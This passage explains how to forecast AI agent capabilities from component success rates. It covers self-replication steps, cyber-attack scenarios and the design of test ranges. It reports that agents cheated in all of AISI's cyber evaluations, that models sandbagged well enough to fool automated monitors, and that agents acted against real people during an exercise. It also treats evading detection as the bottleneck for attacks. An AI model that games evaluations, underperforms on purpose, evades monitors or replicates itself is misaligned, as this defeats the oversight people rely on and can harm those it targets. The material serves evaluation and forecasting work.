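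The average hid large differences between tasks. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early steps of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto new machines and keep it running there. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate in real conditions and had seen no model try to do so unprompted.

The best software horizon has since grown from about two hours to 27 hours. If success on the 11 tasks had kept pace, it would now average around 93%. This is an extrapolation, and it does not show whether models can now manage the later steps.

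### When a project needs every component

When a project needs every part to work, success can go from nearly impossible to likely while average performance rises smoothly. The table shows four invented models and such a project with four components.

| | Component A | B | C | D | Average | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 45% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 58% | 6% |
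| Model 3 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| Model 4 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 70% |

The last column multiplies the four success rates together, assuming that the components fail independently. The average rises by 13 to 18 percentage points with each model, while the chance of finishing the project rises by five points, then 20, then 44. Testing only the whole project would therefore show almost no progress until Model 3, even though the average rises steadily throughout.

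In Irregular's tests of individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. Success on complete scenarios rose much more, from 27% to 59%. If a scenario consisted of eight steps that all had to work, raising the success rate per step from 85% to just under 94% would be enough to produce that rise.

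Multiplying the success rates assumes that components fail independently, which is a simplification. If the same weaknesses cause an agent to fail at several components, its chance of finishing the project is higher than the product, but never higher than its success rate on the hardest component. That limit is 10%, 20%, 50% and 85% for the four models. Agents can also retry a component or find a way around it, as long as nobody notices the failed attempts.

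Forecasters should therefore track the part of a task that agents do worst, rather than their average performance across its parts. For replication, that was copying a model to new machines and keeping it running. For attacks on monitored networks, it may be evading detection. If an agent did everything else perfectly but evaded detection 52% of the time, it would succeed at most 52% of the time, and better programming would not help. A later model that reliably evaded detection could succeed nearly twice as often, with little change in its time horizon on software tasks.

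### What direct tests add

A test of the whole project includes components that nobody thought to list, and it shows how the components interact. AISI could learn that GPT-6 Astra had a skill GPT-5.6 Sol lacked without knowing which skill it was. Direct tests can also lead people to act before they are certain, as OpenAI's early tests of Astra did.

But a range that every new model solves can't show how much further the models could go, and AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also found agents cheating in all its cyber evaluations. On covert sabotage, AISI's *Trends Report* found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but researchers had not caught any doing so on their own.

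The tests can be dangerous too. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs.

Horizon trends can help evaluators decide how hard to make the next test. At the recent rate, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in the five months that Zero Energy took to build. To stay unsolved for six months after that, a new range would have to be too hard for agents with eight times the horizon of those available when work on it began. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.
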